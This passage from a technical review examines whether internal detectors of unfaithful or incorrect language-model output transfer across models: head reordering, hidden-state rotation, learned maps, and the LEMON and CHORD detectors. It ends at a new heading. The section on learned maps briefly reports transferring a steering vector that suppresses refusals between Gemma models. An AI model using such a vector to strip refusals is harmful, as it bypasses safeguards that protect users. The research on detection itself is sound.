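An internal detector identifies its inputs by position, so direct transfer works only if the new model keeps the same information in the same positions. Two models that compute exactly the same thing can still fail this condition, because parts of a language model can swap positions without changing its output.

### Reordering the heads

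Each attention head uses its attention weights to average some numbers computed from the tokens so far, then multiplies the result by its own block of the layer's output matrix. Let Aᵢ be head i's attention weights, Vᵢ the numbers it averages, and Oᵢ its block. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes the layer as a sum over its heads, which for 32 heads is

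layer output = A₁V₁O₁ + A₂V₂O₂ + … + A₃₂V₃₂O₃₂.

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. If heads 5 and 13 are swapped along with their blocks of the output matrix, the layer still computes the same function, so "head 13" need not mean the same thing in two models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues derive the same result and note that every layer can have its own order. A layer with 32 heads has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

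Reordering a model's heads also reorders their lookback ratios, but the detector's weights stay in place. Suppose a model has two heads with ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, and a detector has weights (3, −2) and no constant. The sum is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3, which σ converts to a 91% probability that the text is faithful. If the heads swap places, the sum becomes 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 and the probability falls to 23%, although the model writes the same text and attends to the same tokens.

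Heads normally start training with random weights, and nothing in training favors one order over another. There is therefore no reason to expect similar heads in the same position in two models trained separately. Fine-tuned versions of one base model start with the same heads in the same positions, so there is reason to expect their heads to correspond.

Layers cannot be reordered in this way, because each one works on the output of the layer before. In some models, groups of heads share part of their weights, which leaves fewer possible orders. The argument shows only that heads need not match by position. Two real models may differ in more than the order of their heads, and some heads in one may have no counterpart in the other.

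### Rotating the hidden states

Hidden states have a similar freedom, called a change of basis. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing language models, prove that one can rotate all of a model's hidden states without affecting its predictions. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, and Qᵀ the matrix that undoes it. Multiply the model's initial token vectors by Q, so that each hidden state h becomes hQ. Then replace every matrix W that reads the hidden state with QᵀW, and every matrix that writes to it with WQ. Each block still receives the input it received before, because

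(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW.

The block's output is rotated by Q, so it matches the rotated hidden state. Every block adds its output to the same hidden state, so the same Q must apply from the first layer to the last. The final matrix, which turns the hidden state into predictions, undoes the rotation.

The normalization steps between blocks limit which changes of basis leave a model's output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) lists any invertible matrix as allowed for a purely linear layer, but only rotations and reflections for RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama and many other recent models. RMSNorm divides a hidden state by a measure of its length. A rotation preserves this length, while stretching one axis changes it by different amounts for different hidden states.

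An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the numbers in the hidden state. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all the numbers are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's output. Rotations that keep that direction fixed still do, and with thousands of dimensions there are many of them. Ashkboos and colleagues also show how to convert a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into neighboring matrices.

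A two-dimensional example shows how rotating the hidden states affects a probe. The source model's probe has weights (1, 0) and no constant, so its score before σ is the first number in the hidden state. The target model is the same except that its hidden states are rotated a quarter turn, from (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Answer | Source state | Score | Target state | Score from the same probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
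| Unfaithful 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| Unfaithful 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Faithful 1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | (−2, −1) | −2 |
| Faithful 2 | (−2, −2) | −2 | (2, −2) | 2 |

On the source model, the probe scores both unfaithful answers above both faithful ones, so the AUROC is 1. On the target model, it orders two of the four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.5. Rotating the target states back, from (x, y) to (y, −x), restores every original score, as does giving the probe the weights (0, 1). The target states contain the full signal, so an AUROC near chance after direct transfer doesn't show that the signal is missing.

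### Comparing real models without a map

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to see whether heads match by position. In one RAGTruth example, both models wrote that a Santa Barbara restaurant was open from Monday to Sunday, although its record lists different hours on different days and no opening hours on Monday. The annotators marked "Sunday" as part of an unfaithful span in both answers. At that word, the correlation between the two models' lookback ratios across the 1,024 matched positions was 0.04. For example, head 13 in layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

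They repeated the comparison for all 104 unfaithful words that the two models shared and that each model stored as a single token. The correlation averaged 0.07 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.19. This is good evidence against using one model's detector weights on the other, but weaker evidence that the heads differ in function, because each model was processing its own answer. "Sunday" came at a different position in each answer, and the surrounding text differed too, which changes the ratios even for two heads that work identically. Running both models on the same answer would remove this difference, and comparing two texts within one model would show how high a correlation to expect from identical heads.

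A within-layer reordering of heads should be reversible, but it is hard to find from averages alone because two heads can easily have the same average and do different things. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues paired heads with similar average ratios, the mean AUROC of a lookback detector on unseen models rose only from 0.515 to 0.571, which suggests that some of the pairs were right.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using one model's hidden states, then applied it to another model's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Differences in hidden-state length cannot fully explain this failure, because one test went from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B, and both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

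Deng and colleagues also measured whether the two models consider the same examples similar. For each of n = 5,000 questions, they found the k = 10 others with the most similar hidden states in model A, and did the same in model B. If N_A(s) and N_B(s) are the two lists of neighbors for question s, then

overlap = (1 / nk) × the sum over all s of |N_A(s) ∩ N_B(s)|,

where the bars count the questions on both lists. Random lists would give k / (n − 1), or about 0.002. The raw hidden states gave between 0.03 and 0.11, so on average the models agreed on at most about one neighbor in ten.

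The overlap is 15 to 55 times the chance level, which suggests that the models share some structure despite their different coordinates. A change of basis explains at most part of the difference between them, because the measure compares hidden states by their inner products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. If the models differed only by a rotation, as in the table above, the overlap would be 100%. Some of the remaining difference comes from the text, because here too each model processed its own answers. The shared structure may also have little to do with errors. The overlap would exceed chance even if both models only grouped questions by topic, such as rivers.

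The transfer scores improved when Deng and colleagues replaced the raw hidden states with averages over tokens, weighted by how far apart the tokens' hidden states are. Overlap rose to between 0.17 and 0.30, and AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. They attribute the gain to the relations between tokens, but a weighted average of rotated states is itself rotated, so the weighting alone cannot align two models' coordinates. They also map the hidden states into a common space before averaging, which may explain part of the gain.

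### What agreement on neighbors can establish

The overlap measure comes from research on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. If the hypothesis is right, a detector built for one model should work on another after only a change of coordinates.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in global measures, which compare whole sets of representations, disappeared. The networks still matched in which examples were neighbors, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests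 the same distinction at local and global scales.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this result, arguing that global similarity may have vanished because of how the correction handles a maximum taken over many layers. Global convergence would then remain an open question. The paper also calls neighbor overlap a weak criterion. Overlap falls as the set of examples grows, at least partly because a fixed number of neighbors then covers shorter distances. Deng and colleagues' range of 3% to 11% therefore depends on using ten neighbors among 5,000 questions, and might well have been higher with 500 questions.

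Distances between examples affect whether a linear probe transfers. If one model places a series of examples along a straight line and another places them along a gentle arc, every example can have the same neighbors in both. But no linear map turns the line into the arc, and a flat boundary that separates two groups in one model may not separate them in the other. Neighbor overlap is therefore an encouraging sign for transfer, but a poor substitute for fitting a map between the models and testing a probe through it.

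### Learned maps within a model family

The simplest useful map is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant:

h_old ≈ M h_new + c.

This has the same form as the 7B-to-13B head mapping, with hidden states in place of lookback ratios.

The easiest case is two models with the same architecture but different random starting weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models up to Pythia-70m, concludes that such models compute the same function up to a rotation of their hidden states, and that a single batch of activations is enough to learn the rotation. Unless that rotation is applied, a direction from one model keeps its meaning in the other only if shared input or output weights fix its orientation. The paper gives the same account of checkpoints from one training run, so further training could misalign a probe even within a single model.

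Models of different sizes need a more general map. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps on ordinary web text for three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. To test a map, they ran the first layers of one model, used the map to convert the hidden states, and ran the other model's remaining layers on the result. The table shows how much this raised the second model's next-token loss, a measure of prediction error.

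| Pair | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | +11% | +9.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8.3% |

When the maps went from a smaller model to a larger one, the combined Pythia and Gemma models predicted text worse than the smaller model alone, so the maps lose information that the models use.

A probe may not need that information. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M, mapped the 160M model's hidden states into the smaller model's space, and applied the probes to them. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the 160M model. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the main obstacle to moving a probe can be a coordinate mismatch rather than a missing signal.

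It is uncertain whether a probe for unfaithful text would do as well. For GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as one that detects the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. The Gemma pair showed a similar split with steering vectors, which are directions added to a hidden state to change a model's behavior. Vectors meant to make the model answer in another language worked for some languages and failed for others. Unfaithfulness depends on the meaning of both the answer and its source, so a probe for it could transfer well or badly.

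Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also worked with Gemma-2 2B and 9B and fitted their maps on ten million tokens. Rebuilding one number in the 9B model's hidden state takes 2,304 coefficients and a constant, so they had more than 4,000 tokens for each value they had to fit. A steering vector that suppresses refusals, moved in either direction between the models, had about the same effect as one found on the receiving model. However, the plotted scores average only 15 responses at each steering strength, and Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Steering is also a more forgiving test than detection, because a vector only has to push the model roughly the right way, while a detector has to rank individual answers.

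Both teams used only models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A shared tokenizer makes it easy to pair hidden states token by token. Models from different families often split the same sentence differently, which makes pairing harder.

### Moving an error probe between families

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, avoided the tokenizer problem by using only the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. They fitted a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To rebuild each layer of one model, the map takes a weighted mix of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and converts it to the first model's coordinates. The same small neural network does this conversion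 for every layer.

The team tested the maps with a linear probe trained on the receiving model to detect incorrect answers to TriviaQA questions. The table gives the probe's AUROC on hidden states mapped from the other model. Command-V is an earlier method that pairs layers by relative depth and fits a separate linear regression for each pair.

| Map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
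|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| New map, but with layers paired by depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| New map, with learned mix of layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

All three maps beat chance, even though many of the pairs combine models from different families. Learning which layers correspond adds 0.004 to 0.037. Most of the improvement over Command-V comes from other changes, such as the shared network.

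The low scores for Command-V are weak evidence of how well a linear map could do. Command-V's training text was LIMA, a set of 1,030 conversations, each of which supplied one hidden state per layer. The smallest hidden states among these models have 1,536 numbers, so each regression had more unknowns than examples. Bello and colleagues had thousands of times as much data per unknown. The shared network makes better use of a small dataset because every layer of every prompt gives it another example.

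The full map usually preserved a prompt's identity. On 300 new prompts, the mapped hidden state was closest to the receiving model's own state for the same prompt 81% to 85% of the time. The probe scores are more modest, but they can't show how much the map lost, because the comparison includes no probe trained on the model that supplied the hidden states. If such a probe scored 0.70, the map would be nearly lossless for this purpose, whereas a score of 0.85 would mean that mapping lowered the score by more than 0.15.

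The scores may also partly reflect how hard the questions are. A probe applied at the end of a prompt runs before there is an answer, so it may only be detecting questions that are hard for every model, a problem Ashuach and colleagues had to control for. To detect unfaithful text, the mapped hidden state would have to encode the result of comparing an answer with its source, which neither the TriviaQA probe nor the steering vectors required.

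## Whether a detector can work on a model it has never seen

Using a fitted map means fitting a new one for every new model, on text that both models have processed. In October 2026, two teams presented detectors intended to make this step unnecessary. Each team trained its detector on labeled answers from several models, then ran it with fixed weights on a model that had supplied no training data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON to find the unfaithful spans in RAGTruth from attention weights and token probabilities. CHORD, from Deng and colleagues, uses hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct.

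### Attention as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In LEMON, each node is a token, and each edge joins a token to an earlier one that it attends to. The edge carries the attention weight from every head, arranged in a grid with one row per layer and one column per head (32 by 32 for Llama-2-7B). Each node has a grid of the same shape, which holds the attention weights the token puts on itself. Every cell in this grid also holds the probability the model gave the token.

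Such a graph would be very large for a long document, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues shrink it by leaving out attention between prompt tokens, discarding weights below 0.1 and merging the whole prompt into a single node. They also merge the answer's tokens into windows of eight, and count a window as unfaithful if any of its tokens is. LEMON scores these windows, so its results are more comparable to the window scores of Lookback Lens than to scores for whole answers.

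A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 400-token source puts at most 0.0025 on each token. This is below the cutoff of 0.1, so the head's attention to the source does not appear in the graph. LEMON can register a head that concentrates on particular source tokens, whereas a lookback ratio uses average attention.

LEMON then updates each node with information from the nodes it is linked to. For one head, let hₙ be the 16 numbers that LEMON holds for window n, and let eₘₙ be the numbers it computes from the attention weight between window n and an earlier node m. Leaving out some details, one update replaces hₙ with

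f((1 + ε)hₙ + the sum over m of (hₘ + eₘₙ)),

where ε is a learned number and f is a small neural network. After one or two such updates, a small transformer passes information forward along the windows, again separately for each head. Nothing flows backward, so LEMON can score each window as soon as the model has written it.

### Why reordering the heads cannot change the score

The same f and the same transformer serve every head in every layer. At the end, each window has a list of 16 numbers from each head, z(ℓ, h) for head h in layer ℓ. LEMON averages these lists over all L layers and H heads, and a last network g turns the average into a score:

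score = g((1 / LH) × the sum over all ℓ and h of z(ℓ, h)).

In the earlier example of two heads with ratios of 0.9 and 0.2, swapping the heads lowered the detector's probability from 91% to 23%. Suppose a detector instead applies f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5) to each head's ratio and averages the results. The outputs are 0.4 and 0, and their average is 0.2 whichever head comes first. The detector can average over any number of heads, so the same trained weights run on the 1,600 heads of Llama-2-13B and the 270 heads of the much smaller SmolLM2-135M.

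The drawback of this design is that LEMON cannot give a head a negative weight based on its position in the model. Lookback Lens gives some heads positive weights and others negative weights, and it needs both groups. LEMON can treat two heads differently only if they behave differently on the given text, and only because f is nonlinear. If every step were linear, the score would depend only on the average over heads.

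Bar-Shalom and colleagues built two versions. One lets heads and layers exchange information, ignoring the order of heads and treating the layers as a repeating cycle. They acknowledge that layers have a real order and call the cycle a modeling assumption. The simpler version, described above, ignores depth, so moving heads from one layer to another would not change the score. It did slightly better on average (0.694 against 0.678), and the results below are for this version unless stated otherwise.

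### Training on five models and testing on the sixth

The main experiment uses six models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five of them, with all three RAGTruth tasks combined, and tested it on the sixth, one task at a time. They chose its settings using only data from the five training models. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three tasks.

| Held-out model | Labels from | Token probability | Hidden states | Lookback ratios | Aligned lookback ratios | LEMON |
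|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | People | 0.578 | 0.529 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | People | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | People | 0.676 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.616 | 0.493 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.663 |
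| Mean | | 0.598 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.571 | 0.694 |

Token probability is the most important comparison because it needs no training. It treats a window as suspect if the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. LEMON beats it by about 0.10 on average, but much of that lead comes from question answering, where the gap is 0.18. The gap is 0.05 on summaries and 0.06 on data-to-text. On Mistral-7B's summaries, token probability scores higher, at 0.711 against 0.641 for LEMON and 0.668 for LEMON's other version.

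Part of LEMON's lead does not come from attention. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues removed the graph and trained a transformer on the sequence of token probabilities alone, it scored 0.645, almost halfway from raw token probability to the full LEMON. LEMON with attention but no probabilities scored about the same, at 0.656. Adding attention to the probabilities raises the score by about 0.05. The probability-only transformer can also use a token's position in the answer, so it is a rough control for the possibility that errors simply become more common as an answer goes on.

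The most informative ablation keeps both inputs but replaces the shared updates with ordinary networks that mix the grid's cells by position. The score drops to 0.587, lower than with probabilities alone. This would be expected if the more flexible detector learned what particular positions meant in the five training models and those meanings did not hold in the sixth. The result is good evidence that LEMON can use attention from an unfamiliar model because its updates are shared.

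### Relatives in the training set

As in the observer tests, the training set includes close relatives of the held-out model, which probably makes the test easier. When Llama-2-7B is held out, the training set still includes Llama-2-13B. The other four models also form two pairs, each from a single developer.

In a second experiment, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on one model at a time and tested it on the other five, only one of which is closely related to the training model. LEMON's mean AUROC was 0.669, compared with 0.598 for token probability and 0.531 for the aligned lookback ratios. Its mean on the other five models ranged from 0.643 when trained on Llama-2-7B to 0.690 when trained on Qwen2.5-3B.

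Training on five models instead of one therefore adds only about 0.025, even though it supplies roughly five times as many labeled answers. Most of LEMON's ability to handle a new model seems to come from its design rather than from the variety of its training models, so a team with labels for only one model could still build this kind of detector.

### Labels from another model

For three of the six models, the test labels include text that Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged as unfaithful. For example, it flagged "located in Santa Barbara, CA" in a restaurant description because the address field was empty, although the record listed the city as Santa Barbara. In another description, it flagged a $14 price that one of the supplied reviews states.

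LEMON does worse on the models with labels from Qwen, with a mean of 0.658 on those three and 0.730 on the three with human labels. Most of the difference is in question answering, where the scores are 0.688 and 0.834.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far bad labels could account for this. Suppose a share q of the flagged windows are really faithful and look to the detector like any other faithful window. Against the windows that nobody flagged, these false flags have an AUROC of 0.5. If A is the detector's AUROC on genuine errors, the measured value is

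(1 − q)A + 0.5q.

With A = 0.834, a measured value of 0.688 requires q to be about 0.44. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that a clear majority of the flagged spans they checked were genuine, so q could not plausibly be much higher than that. Over-flagging probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it. Data-to-text also has many false flags, yet LEMON's score there falls by only 0.02. The three newer models also make different errors, and a 256-token limit cut off most of their answers to questions, both of which could contribute to the drop.

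The false flags seem to do less harm in training. Detectors trained only on a Qwen-labeled model had means between 0.672 and 0.690 on the other models, slightly higher than the 0.643 to 0.673 for those trained on a human-labeled one. The order means little, because each detector was tested on a different set of models. But LEMON evidently learned something useful from the noisy labels.

### How strong the alternatives were

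The aligned lookback ratios are the closest thing in this experiment to a mapping between models. The method first pairs layers by relative depth. If the source model has S layers and the target has T, it pairs source layer ℓ with target layer ℓ × T / S, rounded down. For example, layer 16 of a 32-layer model corresponds to layer 20 of a 40-layer model.

Within each pair of layers, the method compares the heads' average lookback ratios. It averages the source heads' ratios over all the training tokens, but the target heads' ratios over only the answer the detector is about to score. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way of matching two lists, then finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. For example, three source heads might average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and three target heads might average 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45. The best pairing matches 0.8 with 0.75, 0.5 with 0.45 and 0.2 with 0.3,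 for a total difference of 0.20.

When both layers have the same number of heads, ranking the heads in each model and pairing them by rank always gives a best match. But the target averages come from a single answer, so heads with similar ratios can change rank from one answer to the next, even within the same model.

When there are several training models, the method aligns every model to the training model with the fewest heads per layer. This is usually Qwen2.5-3B, which has 16 heads in each of 36 layers, so Llama-2-13B keeps only 576 of its 1,600 heads. When Qwen2.5-3B is the test model, the reference is Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 heads per layer. Qwen2.5-3B fills only 16 of those positions, and the other 12 in every layer stay at zero. The aligned detector had its worst score, 0.501, in this case.

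The hidden-state baseline is even weaker. Bar-Shalom and colleagues took layer 24 from every model, padded each hidden state with zeros to 5,120 numbers, and trained one probe on all five models together. Neither the coordinates nor the layers match across models, since padding doesn't align coordinates and layer 24 is 86% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B but 60% of the way up Llama-2-13B. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of how well hidden states could transfer with a proper map between models.

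Neither the LEMON nor the CHORD experiments include an obvious comparison, a regression between model families like the one Chuang and colleagues fitted between two sizes of Llama 2. LEMON's lead over the aligned ratios therefore shows only that it beats a crude alignment. LEMON has the practical advantage of needing nothing from the new model in advance, although a few labels from that model can improve it.

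### Ten more models, answering from memory

Bar-Shalom and colleagues then ran the six trained detectors, unchanged, on ten other models. These models had answered questions from Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, two datasets that mark errors in answers to general-knowledge questions. The models received no source text, so the labels mark incorrect text rather than unfaithful text. People labeled Mu-SHROOM, and an automatic system labeled PsiloQA.

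LEMON had a mean AUROC of 0.677 across the ten models, almost the same as on RAGTruth, compared with 0.538 for token probability. LEMON's scores ranged from 0.551 on Phi-4-mini, where token probability did better (0.597), to 0.794 on SmolLM2-1.7B. Part of LEMON's average lead comes from a version of Pythia-Chat-7B, on which it scored 0.770 and token probability scored 0.363, far below chance. Without that model, the lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.11.

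Each model contributed only 53 to 100 test items, so individual scores could easily be off by several hundredths. The reported spread, typically about 0.02, reflects differences among the six trained detectors, not the uncertainty from having so few test items. Still, the detectors beat token probability on nine of the ten models, even though they were tested on new models, new questions and a new kind of label all at once. On the three models that are later versions or descendants of Mistral-7B, the detectors scored between 0.627 and 0.652, no better than on the models with no relative in the training set.

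The result also makes it unclear what LEMON detects. There was no source text for an answer to be faithful to, and the prompt node contained little beyond the question, so a detector that only checked whether the model uses its source should have failed. LEMON may instead respond to signs of uncertainty, or to the kinds of words that are often wrong, such as names and numbers. The control suggested earlier, changing the source while keeping the answer, would show how much of the RAGTruth score depends on comparing the answer with the source.

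### Stopping an answer early

LEMON scores text as the model generates it, so a system can stop the model when a window of text looks suspect and show the user only what came before. On question answering with Llama-2-13B, which was left out of LEMON's training data, a threshold that let through 90% of the text reduced the rate of unfaithful content by more than 43%. The user would still have received 73% of the answers in full.

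Bar-Shalom and colleagues obtained these figures by trying a range of thresholds on the test answers. Without any labels, someone with a new model could find the threshold that lets through 90% of its text, but could not tell how much unfaithful text was left. The area under the curve of unfaithful content against text shown, which summarizes results across thresholds, averaged 8.9 for LEMON and 12.3 for token probability over all 18 combinations of model and task, where lower is better. LEMON did better in 17 of the 18.

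On the one example that Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed, running the detector added 6% to the time Llama-2-13B needed for each token. The detector itself took 0.3 of the extra 2.6 milliseconds, and extracting the attention weights and updating the graph took the rest.

### How CHORD uses hidden states

CHORD also builds a graph, but from pieces of hidden states. Deng and colleagues take three tokens near the end of an answer and three layers near the middle of the model, which gives nine hidden states. They stretch each one to 8,192 numbers by spacing the original numbers evenly and filling the gaps with zeros, so if a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, every second position in the stretched version is zero. They then cut each stretched hidden state into 64 blocks of 128 numbers. Each block is a node, so the graph has 9 × 64 = 576 nodes, and every node is joined to every other.

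Each edge describes how far apart its two nodes are in layer, token and block, and how similar their contents are. A small attention network uses the edges to update the nodes, combines the nodes into one list of numbers, and uses that list to compute the probability that the answer is correct.

CHORD's design does not guarantee that the score stays the same after a change of coordinates, whereas LEMON gives the same score however the heads are ordered. Rotating a model's hidden states in CHORD mixes numbers from different blocks and changes what every node contains. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the stretching does not align the meaning of individual coordinates. The detector also learns a label for each block position, though block 17 in a Llama model may have nothing in common with block 17 in a Qwen model.

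Some quantities do survive, and the network might learn to rely on them. If h and h′ are the hidden states of two tokens, the squared distance between them is the sum of the squared distances between their blocks:

‖h − h′‖² = ‖h₁ − h′₁‖² + … + ‖h₆₄ − h′₆₄‖².

In a model whose hidden state has 8,192 numbers, a rotation changes the separate terms but not their total. A detector that used such totals would respond to how much the hidden state changes from one token or layer to the next, regardless of the coordinates. This would fit the transfer scores that Deng and colleagues got from distance-weighted averages of hidden states. A version that weighted across layers and blocks as well as tokens scored between 0.69 and 0.73 on a second model. Researchers could test this explanation directly by randomly rotating a test model's hidden states and checking whether CHORD's score changed.

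### Rehearsing on a held-out model

CHORD's training procedure is also designed for transfer. At each step, it holds out one of the training models to stand in for a new one. An extra network, the critic, computes a penalty from the detector's internal features for the remaining models. The procedure then makes two trial updates to the detector, one using only the labels and one using the labels plus the penalty, and measures the error of each resulting detector on the held-out model.

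The critic learns to minimize

tanh(error with the penalty − error without it).

If the error on the held-out model is 0.62 after the plain update and 0.58 after the one with the penalty, this comes to about −0.04, and the critic learns to produce more penalties like that one. Deng and colleagues then make the real update to the detector with the penalty included. In the last tenth of training, the detector learns from all the training models together, and the critic is discarded once training ends. They use no data from the final test model at any stage.

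### Results on an unseen model family

Deng and colleagues used eight models from three families: Llama, Qwen and Ministral. They trained on two families and tested on the third. This test is stricter than LEMON's because the training set contains no model from the tested family. It is also harder than the rehearsal, where two Qwen models stay in the training set when a third is held out.

CHORD's AUROC, averaged over seven benchmarks, was between 0.788 and 0.830 for the eight models. The best method that needs no training was InterrogateLLM, which has the model reconstruct the question from its answer and compares the reconstruction with the original. It scored between 0.707 and 0.737. Four existing trained detectors, three based on hidden states and one on attention, averaged between 0.498 and 0.518 when moved to the new model family. CHORD scored highest in all 56 combinations of model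 and benchmark.

Removing either part of CHORD lowered its overall average from 0.804. The average fell to 0.727 with ordinary training in place of the rehearsal, only slightly above InterrogateLLM's 0.715, and to 0.708 without the attention network that uses the edges. The training procedure contributes much more to CHORD than extra training models did to LEMON, perhaps because CHORD's design leaves it free to learn patterns that hold for only one model.

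Another comparison supports the view that differences in coordinates cause the existing detectors to fail. Deng and colleagues kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The existing detectors' scores rose to between 0.637 and 0.680, while CHORD scored 0.780. What the existing detectors learned therefore carried over to new questions but not to a new model. Unlike LEMON's ten-model test, CHORD's experiments never change the model and the benchmark at the same time.

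### What correctness labels leave open

The seven benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, Python code and calls to software tools. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect. Only two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and CoQA, supply a passage to answer from. Wrong answers on these two are probably often unfaithful to the passage, and CHORD scored between 0.782 and 0.837 on them for the Llama and Qwen models. But a correct answer with an unsupported detail could still be marked correct. CHORD's results are therefore indirect evidence about unfaithful text, and they include no summaries.

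A detector trained on correctness labels could also learn which kinds of question are hard for every model, a shortcut that Ashuach and colleagues had to control for. Deng and colleagues kept the test questions out of training, so CHORD could not have memorized them, but the training and test questions come from the same benchmarks. They also counted refusals such as "I don't know" as truthful, and a detector can recognize these from the words alone.

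Deng and colleagues compared CHORD with methods that need no training and with probes transferred from other models, but not with the natural control, a classifier trained on the text of the questions and answers. Without that comparison, it is uncertain how much of the 0.80 comes from hidden states and how much from features visible in the text.

LEMON's experiments also leave out trained text classifiers and the fixed observer, which is probably the strongest alternative to LEMON on unfaithful text. In the tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, observer probes lost at most about 0.02 on generators missing from their training data. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similarly small loss for a detector that scores individual tokens. Its mean AUROC was 0.808 on held-out generators, compared with 0.840 when training and test data came from the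 same distribution. One of those generators was GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public, so this result is also closer to an observer's than to LEMON's.

These figures come from different models and test sets, and Rathmayr and colleagues scored whole answers, so we can't conclude from them that an observer beats LEMON. A fair comparison would score the same human-labeled windows with an observer, LEMON, a text classifier and a fitted map. LEMON could still be the better choice for stopping an answer partway, because it doesn't need a second model.

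## How much survives a change of task, domain or language

An internal detector can also fail on the same model when the task, subject or language changes. In published tests, a probe lost almost no performance on a second set of news articles, but probes can fall to chance when the answer format or language is new. For most of the larger changes, researchers labeled answers as correct or incorrect, so their results are only indirect evidence about unfaithful text.

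### A new dataset for the same task

O'Neill and colleagues trained their observer probe to detect unfaithful text in news summaries from either CNN/DM or XSum, then tested it on the other dataset. The probe's F1 was at least 0.97 on the dataset it was trained on, and they report a minimal loss on the other. A simple measure of how many of a summary's phrases are missing from the article fell from 0.78 on CNN/DM to 0.42 on XSum. If half the sentences were unfaithful, flagging every sentence would have scored 0.67, so a better threshold alone would have recovered most of that loss.

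The two datasets used different articles, but GPT-4.1-mini wrote the test sentences for both from the same prompts, so the errors were made in the same way. A probe that had learned only the wording of deliberately invented details would therefore transfer very well. The result shows that a change of news source alone barely reduces the probe's performance.

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) studied errors that models made on their own. They say earlier research had found that these differ from errors written on request. They collected Wikipedia facts with references dated after May 23, 2024, too late for the four models to have learned them in training. The models answered questions about these facts from retrieved passages, but for half of the questions the passage with the answer was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unfaithful tokens. The detector is a small network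 that reads the middle layer of Qwen3-4B. They trained it together with a low-rank adapter, which changed the model's hidden states.

The detector's AUROC for whole answers was 0.949 on its own test set and 0.874 on questions from RAGTruth, which it had not seen in training. Lookback Lens scored almost the same on those questions (0.875), although it was trained on RAGTruth, with the same Qwen model. LettuceDetect, which uses only the text and was also trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.919 on RAGTruth's questions but only 0.658 on the Wikipedia questions.

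The Wikipedia dataset may not be the reason for this difference, because the two detectors also differ in design and the published comparison does not include the same detector trained on RAGTruth. The score of 0.949 may also be somewhat inflated. When the passage is missing, a refusal is usually faithful and an attempted answer usually isn't, so a detector can do well by recognizing refusals. On HDM-Bench, another set of questions with passages, the detector scored 0.727, so performance can drop substantially even when only the dataset changes and the task is still question answering.

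### New subjects

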